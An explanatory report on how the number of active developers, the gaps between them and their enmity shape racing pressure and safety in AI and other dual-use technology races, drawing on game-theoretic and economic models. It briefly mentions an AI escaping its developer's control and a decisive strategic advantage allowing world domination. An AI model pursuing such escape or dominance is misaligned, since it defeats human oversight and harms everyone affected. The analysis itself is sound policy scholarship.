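# How the number of active developers shapes competitive pressure in technology races

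## What are an active developer, a technology race and competitive pressure?

A technology race occurs when at least two developers speed up, or accept more risk, because each expects to lose something if another finishes first. The developers can be laboratories, firms or states. Economists have built formal models of patent races since the 1970s, and scholars of international politics have studied arms races separately. Over the past decade or so, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from both. Much of the concern is about dual-use technologies, which have civilian uses and also military or harmful ones. Nuclear technology, biotechnology, human genetic enhancement and AI are all dual-use to some degree. The usual intuition is that developers race harder when there are more of them.

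The number of developers in a race and how close they are to each other are different quantities. Suppose two firms are working on the same machine and one is a month ahead. The leader loses its lead if it stops for five weeks to test its product. Now suppose that in another industry twenty firms are working on a machine, with the leader three years ahead of the second and the rest trailing at similar distances. That leader could stop for half a year and still come first by a wide margin, so it is under less pressure even though it has nineteen rivals. A third quantity is enmity, meaning how much a developer loses when a rival succeeds instead of itself. If the two close firms had the same owner, enmity would be low, and a gap of a month might not hurry either of them.

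Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), separate these quantities in a small model. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its product then works with a probability equal to its safety level and causes a disaster otherwise. When every team can see every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1 (full safety). Δ is the gap in capability between the two best teams, and e is enmity, on a scale from 0 (a team does not care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader runs an 80% risk of disaster. Widening the gap to 0.5 lowers the risk to 50%, while halving the enmity instead lowers it to 60%.

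That formula does not include the number of teams. The number matters only because the model draws capabilities at random from a common range, so the top two teams tend to be closer together when there are more teams. The average gap between them is a third of the range with two teams and a twenty-first of it with twenty. Real capabilities need not be spread like a random draw, as the example of the twenty strung-out firms shows.

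Competitive pressure is the change in a developer's speed, spending or care that its rivals cause. It can vary a lot even when the number of developers stays the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) matched participants in pairs. Each round, they chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that added to their own risk of a setback. Participants chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind. These findings are exploratory and came after the data failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. The effect of the opponent's last move was consistent across the paper's specifications. The effect of position was less robust, as it was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p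 = 0.113). Because every race had only two participants, the experiment cannot show what effect a third would have had.

### Who counts, and towards what goal

An active developer is a laboratory, firm or state that is spending resources to reach a given technical goal. A latent developer could start such work soon but has not. Nuclear specialists make the same distinction. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, uses "nuclear latency" for the ability to develop a bomb quickly, which a country gains once it has the expertise and facilities to enrich uranium. It warns against equating latency with proliferation. Latent developers complicate any count of developers, since an active developer may speed up because of a rival that has not yet started.

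The number of developers also depends on whether one counts countries, firms or research groups inside firms. The AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI tracks come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta on the American side and from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai on the Chinese side, with a few more elsewhere. These ten firms count as only two rivals if one counts by country.

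How close a race looks also depends on whether we compare models, firms or countries. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until February 2024. Epoch AI found that 17 models then led in turn up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. These short leads somewhat overstate how close the race between firms was, because some were ended by the same firm's next model (OpenAI's o1 displaced its own o1-mini, and its GPT-5 displaced o3-pro), and other changes at the top were within the margin of error. The race between countries was much less close. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every leading model was American, and the best Chinese model trailed by an average of seven months, never by less than four.

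Whether to count firms or countries depends on whose decision is at issue. A firm considering whether to delay a release has nine others to worry about. A government considering whether to require safety tests may have only one, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accordingly treats the United States and China as the presumed parties. Rivalry between two countries can also loosen the rules under which five American firms compete with one another. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson collect statements by American politicians and lobbyists who cite the race with China as a reason to regulate AI firms lightly at home.

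The number of active developers also depends on the goal used to define them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to reason across a wide range of domains. The largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. Hardly any of the 72 can have been competing to build the world's most advanced system, so a count of AGI developers would have been far higher than a count of frontier developers that year. Even for a fixed goal, the count depends on how projects are found. The institute's earlier survey identified 45 projects active in 2017, but better search methods later raised the figure for that year to 70. Comparing the published totals of 45 and 72 would therefore suggest rapid growth, although the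 number of projects barely changed.

### Races, arms races and diffusion

In an arms race, states build up stocks of weapons against each other. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies to AI a strict definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace gave in 1979. Wallace required the military spending of two or more states to grow abnormally fast at the same time, by more than 10% a year when 4 to 5% is normal. The states must have roughly comparable capabilities, and the growth must come from their rivalry rather than from domestic causes. The US military spent about $5 billion on AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, or 0.7% of the defence budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have added less than one percentage point to the budget's growth. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and preferred to speak of a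 competition over adoption.

Unlike an arms race, a technology race does not require rising spending. Two firms with flat budgets are in a technology race if each cuts a month of testing for fear of falling behind the other. So even if there is no arms race in AI, there may still be a technology race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* acknowledges that nations may be in a race to adopt AI across their industries.

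Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of the ability to make it, from the first developer to others. A hospital that buys a scanner ten years after the first one went on sale takes part in diffusion but not in a race. In practice, diffusion and racing overlap. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods, but the release alone proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek followed with a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude from episodes like this that a leader who accelerates often speeds up its competitors too. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades.

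### Terms from the formal models

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a developer succeeds, given that nobody has yet. A laboratory with a constant hazard rate of 10% a year has a one in ten chance of succeeding this year and, if nobody succeeds, the same chance next year.

In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might gradually reach one by repeatedly reducing safety a little in response to each other, until no team would gain from a further cut. The resulting equilibrium may be bad for all of them.

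A race is winner-take-all if the first to finish gets nearly the whole prize. Patent races come close to this. People dispute whether the AI race does, and Arbel and Tokson doubt it, partly because users switch between models based on cost and convenience.

Decisiveness is how much a small advantage in strength or speed raises the chance of winning. It differs from "winner-take-all", which describes how the reward is divided. A lottery with a single jackpot is winner-take-all but hardly decisive, since one more ticket barely raises the chance of winning. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

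### What the number of developers might change

The claim that more developers "fuel a race" can mean several things. One is that a race forms where there would otherwise have been none. Whether this happens depends on what developers expect, so a false belief is enough to set one off. A state that wrongly thinks it is behind can start to cut corners, a danger that Emery-Xu and colleagues take seriously. Arbel and Tokson go further and suggest that talk of a race can produce one, as each side's investment alarms the other.

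Or they may mean that the work goes faster, which can happen without a race. Twenty laboratories that had never heard of each other would make more attempts than two, and one of them would probably succeed sooner. Rivals can also be desperate to speed up but have to wait for the same scarce equipment.

Finally, competition may be the reason developers do the work. They may instead be motivated by curiosity, profit, national prestige or the wish to do good, and their own accounts are a poor guide to their motives. Most projects in GCRI's survey said their goal was to benefit humanity or advance knowledge. Corporate projects seldom mentioned profit, though GCRI presumes that many sought it.

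Carelessness does not prove that a developer faces competition. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline, and no rival developer was involved.

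Several other factors tend to change with the number of developers, and it is easy to mistake their effects for the effect of the number itself. The most obvious is the size of the prize. A larger prize attracts more developers and gives each of them a reason to hurry, so crowded fields would look hasty even if no developer cared how many others there were. The leader's advantage also shrinks, on average, as more developers enter. Enmity may rise or fall depending on who joins, since a first firm from a hostile country may affect it differently than a tenth firm from a friendly one. What rivals know about each other matters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that news about capabilities has opposing effects on risk, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close compete more.

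Much of the theory studies these other variables with the number of developers fixed at two. The draft paper *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states that differ in technical knowledge, in how sharply safety trades off against performance, and in enmity. In its later version, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In *The IAEA Solution*, whether a leader and a laggard can avoid a race depends on the gap between them and the size of the reward. These models are good evidence that pressure can change while the number of developers stays the same, but they don't cover the effect of adding a third or a tenth developer.

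### The prisoner's dilemma, and whether races fit it

People who think a race is impossible to stop usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, two players each choose whether to hold back or go ahead. Each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead even though both would prefer that neither did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a nuclear example. Building weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that alone has them can take 2 from the other. If both abstain, each gets 0, and if both build, each gets −1. If only one builds, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. Each state therefore does better by building, whether the other abstains (1 instead of 0) or builds (−1 instead of −2).

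According to the essay, this arithmetic changes when the technology may destroy its maker. Let W be both the value of winning and the cost of losing, and let p be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, a catastrophe that costs both sides D. If both hold back, each gets 0. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD, which is better than 0 only if p is below W/(W + D). Above that threshold, neither side wants to build if the other abstains, and the game becomes a stag hunt, which has one equilibrium where both abstain and another where both build. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if the two are equally large.

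*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that self-interest could lead states towards a moratorium. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. By the essay's formula, that risk produces a stag hunt once catastrophe is about six times as bad as victory is good. If there is no finish line, as Arbel and Tokson claim, then W, the value of victory, is smaller than politicians suppose, which also makes a stag hunt more likely.

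The weak point is that p, W and D are matters of opinion. With the nine-to-one values, a government that puts the risk at 2% is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and it may face one that puts the risk at 20%. A stag hunt can also end in a race, because building is still the better reply to a rival that builds. In the essay's model, the cost of losing doesn't change the threshold, but it does affect how much a side suffers if it abstains and its rival builds. That may be why *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind a rival. The practical problem in a stag hunt is assurance, since each side has to be able to check that the other has really stopped.

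## What decides how many developers can take part?

A government can more easily check whether its rivals have stopped work on a technology if few organisations are capable of that work. How many are capable depends on the money, equipment, skill and time a newcomer needs before it can compete, together called the entry cost. In the simplest economic models, developers keep entering until the expected prize no longer covers this cost. Scholars of military technology disagree about what the entry cost consists of and whether it is lower for latecomers than it was for the pioneer, so they expect different numbers of developers.

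### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that a state can adopt a new way of fighting only if it has the money to buy or build the equipment and if its armed forces can change how they recruit, train and operate. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The more money or organizational change an innovation requires, the fewer states adopt it and the more slowly it spreads.

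Horowitz's later article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), lists the factors behind each requirement. The financial requirement depends on the price of each unit and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational requirement depends on how much the innovation disrupts what the armed forces see as their main task and whether it threatens the standing of an elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

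The aircraft carrier shows how cost and organisation can both limit the number of developers. The British navy, which was the best in the world at using battleships, invented the carrier in 1918 and at first wanted it only for launching planes to spot for them. The Japanese and American navies changed naval warfare by using the carrier as a mobile airfield instead. This took expensive ships and a differently organised navy, so after the Second World War carrier technology spread further than the practice of carrier warfare, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Most naval powers dropped out of the competition, sided with the United States or looked for ways to counter its carriers. Far more countries chose submarines and anti-ship missiles than tried to build carrier fleets. The high entry cost limited the number of carrier developers and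 pushed other countries into developing cheaper weapons.

How much an innovation costs and how much reorganisation it requires do not always go together. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required little reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap, but Horowitz argues that it is hard for an established organisation to adopt, and he points out that the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never did, while al-Qaeda did. He tested this by using a group's age to measure its flexibility, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, think its size would have been a better measure. Their criticism weakens the terrorism case but does not affect the naval one.

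The theory is better at predicting who can adopt a technology than who will. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons preferred an alliance with the United States and remained latent developers. For AI, Horowitz left open how many developers there will be in his 2018 article. If military uses stay close to commercial ones, they should spread quickly to many countries. If the important uses come out of closed defence research, or if only the richest can afford the computing power, a few states will keep them to themselves for longer. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he leans towards rapid spread because AI has so many uses and so many organisations work on it.

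### Is copying still cheap?

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that rising states no longer save time or money by imitating them. They give this as the reason China has struggled to bring its jet fighters up to the American standard. Many scholars have assumed that rising states enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", because they can use research that others have paid for. Gilli and Gilli accept that imitation once worked, as when Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War. Horowitz adds that newcomers like Germany had no large old fleet to rebuild or abandon.

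The difficulty is making all the parts work together. A small fault in a fighter's engine or software can ruin its mission, and the imitator has to find every such fault. Gilli and Gilli write in War on the Rocks that a modern fighter runs on millions of lines of software, and that software with 5.9 defects per thousand lines will cause problems that take a long time to fix. At that rate, each million lines would contain about 5,900 defects. A spy who steals the design does not get the experience of the engineers who tracked down the original faults. Much of what they know is tacit, meaning they learned it by doing the work and could not fully write it down. In 2019 The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* described even a 0.1% chance of engine failure as unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, and placed China behind in both engines and aerospace software.

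If Gilli and Gilli are right, a rich state can become an active developer of advanced fighters whenever it likes, but may not become a serious rival for decades. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), an article in the same magazine, objects that they say little about the arms trade. Great powers sell weapons technology and build weapons jointly with other countries, which may spread know-how more effectively than cyber-espionage does. The leader itself may therefore make it easier for other countries to enter the race, though it can choose which ones to help.

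Their argument probably fits some parts of AI better than others. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that rivals can copy some methods easily, but the most advanced chip-making machines are much closer to the jet fighter in how hard they are to copy.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that adopting a technology broadly across an economy matters more than being first to develop it. A country with no leading laboratory could do well if its factories, hospitals and offices used the technology widely. On this view, the number of frontier developers is a poor guide to who will gain power, and a government has less reason to panic when another one appears abroad. This is reassuring only as long as countries without a leading developer can get the technology. Even then, *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that access does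 not always lead to use. CSIS also notes that a growing number of American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run. Some of America's success in adopting AI therefore depends on Chinese development.

### What happens when costs fall

Entry costs can also fall without any change of policy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware's computing power per dollar had been doubling about every two years, and better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for this task every nine months. Over four years, hardware would cut the cost fourfold and algorithms fortyfold, for a combined factor of about 160, which is close to the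 actual fall of at least 200-fold.

An investment of *i* dollars buys an amount of computation *f*ₕ(*i*), which produces a model with performance *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions rise over time, so each year it takes less money to reach a given performance, and a given sum buys better performance. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect lets more developers reach a fixed level of performance, while the performance effect helps every developer, including the leader.

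Suppose that training a model good enough to translate legal contracts costs $100 million. Firm A has a training budget of $1 billion, firm B has $100 million, and twenty small firms have $10 million each, so only A and B can enter the market. If training then becomes ten times cheaper, all twenty-two firms can enter. But every firm's budget now buys ten times as much computation as before, so A can still afford ten times as much as B and a hundred times as much as any of the small firms.

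In this example A keeps its lead without extending it, because everyone benefits equally and no budget changes. If A doubled its budget while the others kept theirs the same, it could afford twenty times as much computation as B. Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why the largest developers have tended to move further ahead. First, these developers have raised their spending faster than others. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Second, they employ many of the best researchers and have become less willing to publish what those researchers discover.

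The gap closes if there is a limit to how good, or how useful, a model can be. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them now achieves almost nothing. If contract translation reaches such a limit, A's extra computation is wasted and all twenty-one rivals can compete with it. Even then, A may keep its customers by building the translator into other products they already use. Where customers pay only to beat an opponent, as in share trading or a lawsuit, a tiny advantage in performance can still be worth a great deal.

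### When does an early lead last?

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models whether a lead in AGI would last or erode. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader may be ahead in AI quality, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in computing hardware. These gaps shrink as the follower imitates the leader and as the leader runs out of new uses. They widen when using AI generates experience that improves it, when better AI leads to more use, and when the resulting income pays for more hardware.

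If hardware is plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement, the lead grows when βρ > λₓλ_z. β measures how strongly use improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology increases use. λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would change by themselves. Both are negative, which means the gaps would shrink. If each gap would close at a rate of 20% a year, λₓλ_z is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the lead shrinks. With both at 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower imitates as fast as before.

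Scarce hardware slows the leader down, but doesn't always stop the follower from falling further behind. The leader can spend its extra income on more hardware than the follower can afford, which lets it use more AI and earn still more. A lead can also grow because AI speeds up AI research, so the developer with better AI can improve it faster.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The two blocs returned towards parity in only about 20% of them, whether the leader began with a head start of three months or two years. But where investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with the shorter head start and 62% with the longer one.

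These shares depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The simulations drew λₓ uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, where a positive value means that AI speeds up its own improvement. About five in eight runs therefore assumed this, and those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. A reader who thinks self-accelerating progress is unlikely should expect many more leads to erode. The model also assumes that AGI works reliably and can fully replace human labour, and it leaves out alliances.

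The simulations include only two blocs, so they don't show what a third would do. They do show that the number of active developers can overstate competitive pressure. A follower whose disadvantage keeps growing may go on spending as much as it can, and so still count as active, long after the leader has stopped worrying about it.

### Changing the number on purpose

Secrecy makes entry harder because newcomers must rediscover what the leader knows. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observe that methods can still spread through leaks, employees who change jobs, or independent discovery by another laboratory. Publishing a model's parameters makes entry easier by giving outsiders a model they could not have afforded to train, and the developer cannot undo the release.

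Export controls raise costs for every developer in the target country. A leader's controls may keep laggards out or hold them back. They may also lead the target country to develop its own chips or machine tools, which would add developers in those industries even if the number of AI developers fell. A follower that controls an important supply can also impose controls on a leader. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own, combining tight controls on advanced computing with restrictions on supply chains. Strong measures of this kind prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs where AI did not speed up its own improvement (based on only about 80 runs), but in only 12% of runs where it did.

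The effect of a merger depends on who merges, even when the same number of teams remains. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the leader is ahead by 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. A merger between any two would leave two teams. If the top two merge and their combined capability stays at 0.9, the lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. But if the bottom two merge and together reach 0.88, the lead shrinks to 0.02 and the risk rises to 98%.

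A joint project between states works much like a merger, and it can also reduce enmity if the members share the results. But the members also learn from one another, so if the project breaks up, each can start its own programme at a much lower entry cost than before. A joint project may therefore reduce the number of active developers today but increase the number of capable latent ones.

### Sharing knowledge to keep a laggard out

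A leader can also give a laggard a reason not to compete. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper from 2022, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model two states pursuing transformative AI. In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery may turn out to be the transformative one. The states split the benefits of shared knowledge, while the leader keeps all the benefits of what it alone knows. The first state to reach transformative AI gains in every later period, and the other loses.

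Under the bargain, the laggard does no research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either breaks the bargain, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to finish first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

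Whether a laggard will accept a deal to stay out of the race depends on how far behind it is and how valuable ordinary discoveries are. If these discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out, in some cases without being offered anything. If they are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the gap. For values in between, and under some further conditions, a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. The paper gives an example in which a deal works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader sees too little danger to be willing to share its discoveries.

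This middle range appears when discoveries come quickly, when each has only a small chance of being the transformative one, and when the stakes are high. High stakes make the leader more afraid of losing, and so more willing to share with a laggard that is still some way behind. When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing in their example from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share, however large or small the gap is.

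Paying the laggard cash to stop its research can fail where sharing knowledge with it works. With only cash, the laggard falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal or break it early. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a lasting reason to honour the agreement. The number of active developers then falls from two to one, but only because the laggard remains a capable latent developer.

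*The IAEA Solution* also tests what happens when one side can cheat undetected. If the laggard can do research in secret, a deal can still hold when the transformative discovery is far off or accidents are likely or severe. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share something on a fixed schedule, though this sometimes fails when bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share.

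The model has only two players. Its main real-world illustration, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had many more, and the paper treats them as two groups, those with the bomb and those without. Several laggards at different distances behind the leader would be harder to satisfy than one. If each pair behaved as in the example, a leader with one rival a single discovery behind and another three behind could not make a deal with either.

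### The objection from concentrated power

Even when a sharing deal works, one state wins the race, and in Stafford and Trager's model the laggard is harmed by losing in every period after the leader succeeds. The deal makes accidents less likely during the race but doesn't limit what the leader can do after winning. The model includes only the welfare of the two participants, and people outside the deal may fare even worse. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that less competition could delay technologies that would have benefited others. During the negotiations over the nuclear treaty, many states without nuclear weapons complained that it would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots.

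A single leading firm raises similar concerns on a smaller scale. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to face less competition, or even have a monopoly, when a new capability first appears, and note that these developers might use exclusionary tactics to hold back smaller competitors. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". Sytsma says that whether dominance would be worse than continued competition would depend on who achieved it and how they used it.

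The case for fewer developers is that each one is another source of accidents and misuse. Pilz and colleagues warn that coordination becomes harder as more people become able to train dangerous models, and they think governments can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, by supervising a few large developers. The case is stronger if the least careful developer could cause a catastrophe alone, and weaker if the greater threat is that the most powerful developer will abuse its position, because someone then needs to be able to resist it.

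But a newcomer can only resist the leader if it is reasonably close. The twenty small firms in the translation example would not restrain firm A, although any of them might misuse what they had built. When falling costs add developers far behind the leader, this can give more people the means to do harm while leaving power as concentrated as before. People who fear domination therefore have more reason to want a strong second developer than many weak ones, although in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close second also makes the leader cut corners.

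A joint project could avoid some of this conflict, because several parties can share control of one developer. Several states could run one laboratory and each have the right to halt its work. They would then have to make sure that no member was running a second laboratory at home.

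## Do more developers make a technology arrive sooner?

Export controls, mergers and knowledge-sharing deals can all change how many developers are active. People who want to change the number often hope that fewer developers will delay a technology or that more will speed it up. How much the number affects the arrival date depends on whether the other developers change their effort when one joins or leaves.

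### The arithmetic of first success

Suppose n developers work independently, each with the same constant hazard rate λ of success. Their combined hazard rate is nλ, so the average wait for the first success is 1/(nλ). If λ is 10% a year, the average wait is ten years with one developer, five years with two, two years with five and one year with ten.

When one of n developers leaves, the average wait rises from 1/(nλ) to 1/((n − 1)λ), a delay of 1/(n(n − 1)λ). The delay is five years if there were originally two developers, half a year if there were five, and about six weeks if there were ten.

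The six-week delay is an average of two outcomes. When one of ten equal developers leaves, there is a nine in ten chance that one of the others would have finished first anyway, so the arrival date doesn't change. Otherwise, the developer who left would have been first, and the technology arrives 1.1 years later on average.

### Will someone else do it anyway?

A developer under pressure to stop work on a dangerous technology may reply that someone else will do it anyway. This is nearly right if the developer has nine equal rivals, since its departure would delay the technology only slightly, but leaving a single equal rival to work alone would double the wait.

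The reply is also less convincing when several developers give it at once. If five of the ten leave, the average wait doubles from one year to two. Each of the five would have estimated that its own departure adds six weeks, and those estimates add up to less than seven months. The actual delay is a year, because each departure adds more delay when fewer developers remain.

The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, but developers in the same field read the same papers and often use the same methods, so their attempts may all fail together. Suppose nine laboratories pursue one method and a tenth pursues another, and each method has a 50% chance of being workable at all. Adding more laboratories to the nine does not improve their method's 50% chance, but the tenth laboratory raises the chance that the technology ever arrives from 50% to 75%. If the tenth left, the technology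 might never arrive, whereas losing one of the nine would at worst cause a short delay.

Developers also differ in skill. Suppose that nine have a hazard rate of 5% a year and the tenth has one of 55%. The average wait is one year, as before. If one of the nine leaves, the technology arrives 19 days later on average, but if the strongest leaves, it arrives almost 15 months later. A laboratory that claims to have the best researchers in the world can't also claim that its departure would make no difference, unless those researchers would go to its rivals.

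The history of science gives the reply some support. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers on the telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, examined 264 cases and argued in 1961 that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would have had several discoverers if the others had not stopped work when they heard that somebody had finished.

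These lists leave out discoveries that only one person would ever have made. The historian Derek de Solla Price tried to allow for them in 1963 by comparing discoveries to apples that blindfolded people pick at random. If there are as many people as apples, about 37% of the apples stay on the tree, one person reaches for each of another 37%, and two or more reach for each of the remaining 26%. Price found that this gave roughly the right ratio of double to triple discoveries in Merton's cases. If he was right, someone who makes a discovery can expect a 63% chance that somebody else would have made it too. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later fitted a similar model to a longer list of 579 cases. The fit is suggestive at best, because people don't choose research problems at random.

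Multiple discovery is also weak evidence about the length of delays. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but they had little influence until Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns arrived at them 34 years later, in 1900.

### When developers respond to their rivals

Around 1980, several economists modelled patent races in which firms choose how much to spend based on their rivals' spending. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) assumes that each firm pays once, at the start, for a hazard rate, meaning its chance of succeeding in each period if it hasn't yet succeeded, which then stays constant. Each firm in the model spends less when it has more rivals, because a new rival lowers its chance of winning but not its cost, which it can't recover if another firm wins.

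Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, got the opposite result by changing one assumption. In their model, firms pay a running cost that stops as soon as anyone succeeds, and each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals. A new rival still reduces a firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens the race and so reduces what the firm expects to pay. Firms spend faster because they gain more by winning now when there are more rivals. A firm that wins gives up its place in a race that would otherwise have continued, and that place is worth less with more rivals because one of them will probably win soon.

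Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, the interest rate is 5%, and a firm's yearly hazard rate is a tenth of the square root of its spending in millions of dollars. In Loury's model, going from two firms to five reduces each firm's initial payment from about $12.4 million to $7.8 million and the average wait from 17 months to under nine. In Lee and Wilde's model, the same change raises each firm's yearly spending from about $12 million to about $20 million and shortens the average wait from about 17 months to between five and six.

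In both models, under fairly mild conditions, the invention comes sooner when there are more firms. Loury also found that firms spend more than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores that its own success would deprive the others of the prize. Firms in a faster race can therefore waste a lot of money on duplicated work.

In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) considers running costs more realistic than up-front costs, since firms can and would stop spending once a rival has the patent. Most research involves both kinds of cost. A company building an experimental fusion reactor pays for much of the equipment before it has any results, but pays its engineers every month. A new rival might lead it to build a smaller reactor but hire more engineers.

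In Reinganum's model, firms can adjust their research effort over time. With perfect patent protection, each firm does more research when it has more rivals, but it may do less when imitators can share the reward. In her example, an imitator earns as much as the inventor, and each firm receives 4P/(n + 1)², where n is the number of firms and P is the value of a monopoly over the invention. If P is $100 million, each firm gets about $44 million when there are two firms, $11 million when there are five and $3 million when there are ten. As the number of firms grows, each does less research and their combined research also falls, so the invention comes later. A technology that rivals can copy within months may be closer to this example than to a patent race.

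All these models use a hazard rate that does not depend on past work. A firm that has been searching for ten years is no closer to success than one that spends the same amount but started yesterday. In other models, firms must complete a series of stages, and a firm that falls behind tends to give up. If progress is certain, even the slightest lead makes the other firm drop out at once.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, models a race between two firms whose hazard rates depend on accumulated knowledge as well as current effort. A firm tends to ease off as its knowledge grows, because its past work may still win it the prize. The firm that is behind eventually works harder than the leader. Total spending is not always highest when the two are level, so the relation between closeness and pressure is less simple than it looks in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.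 Accumulated knowledge also matters for the argument that someone else will do it anyway, because a newcomer with the same budget can't immediately replace a developer that has spent ten years on the problem.

### The Tullock contest and free entry

In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each player chooses how much effort to put in, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Loury's race has a similar structure, since a firm's chance of being first is its share of the combined hazard rate.

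If the prize is V, a player that spends x when total effort is X expects to gain Vx/X − x. It increases its effort until another dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. With n identical players, X equals nx, so each spends (n − 1)V/n² and all of them together spend (n − 1)V/n. Each wins V/n on average, which leaves an expected net gain of V/n². For a prize of 100, the results are:

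| Players | Effort per player | Total effort | Net gain per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
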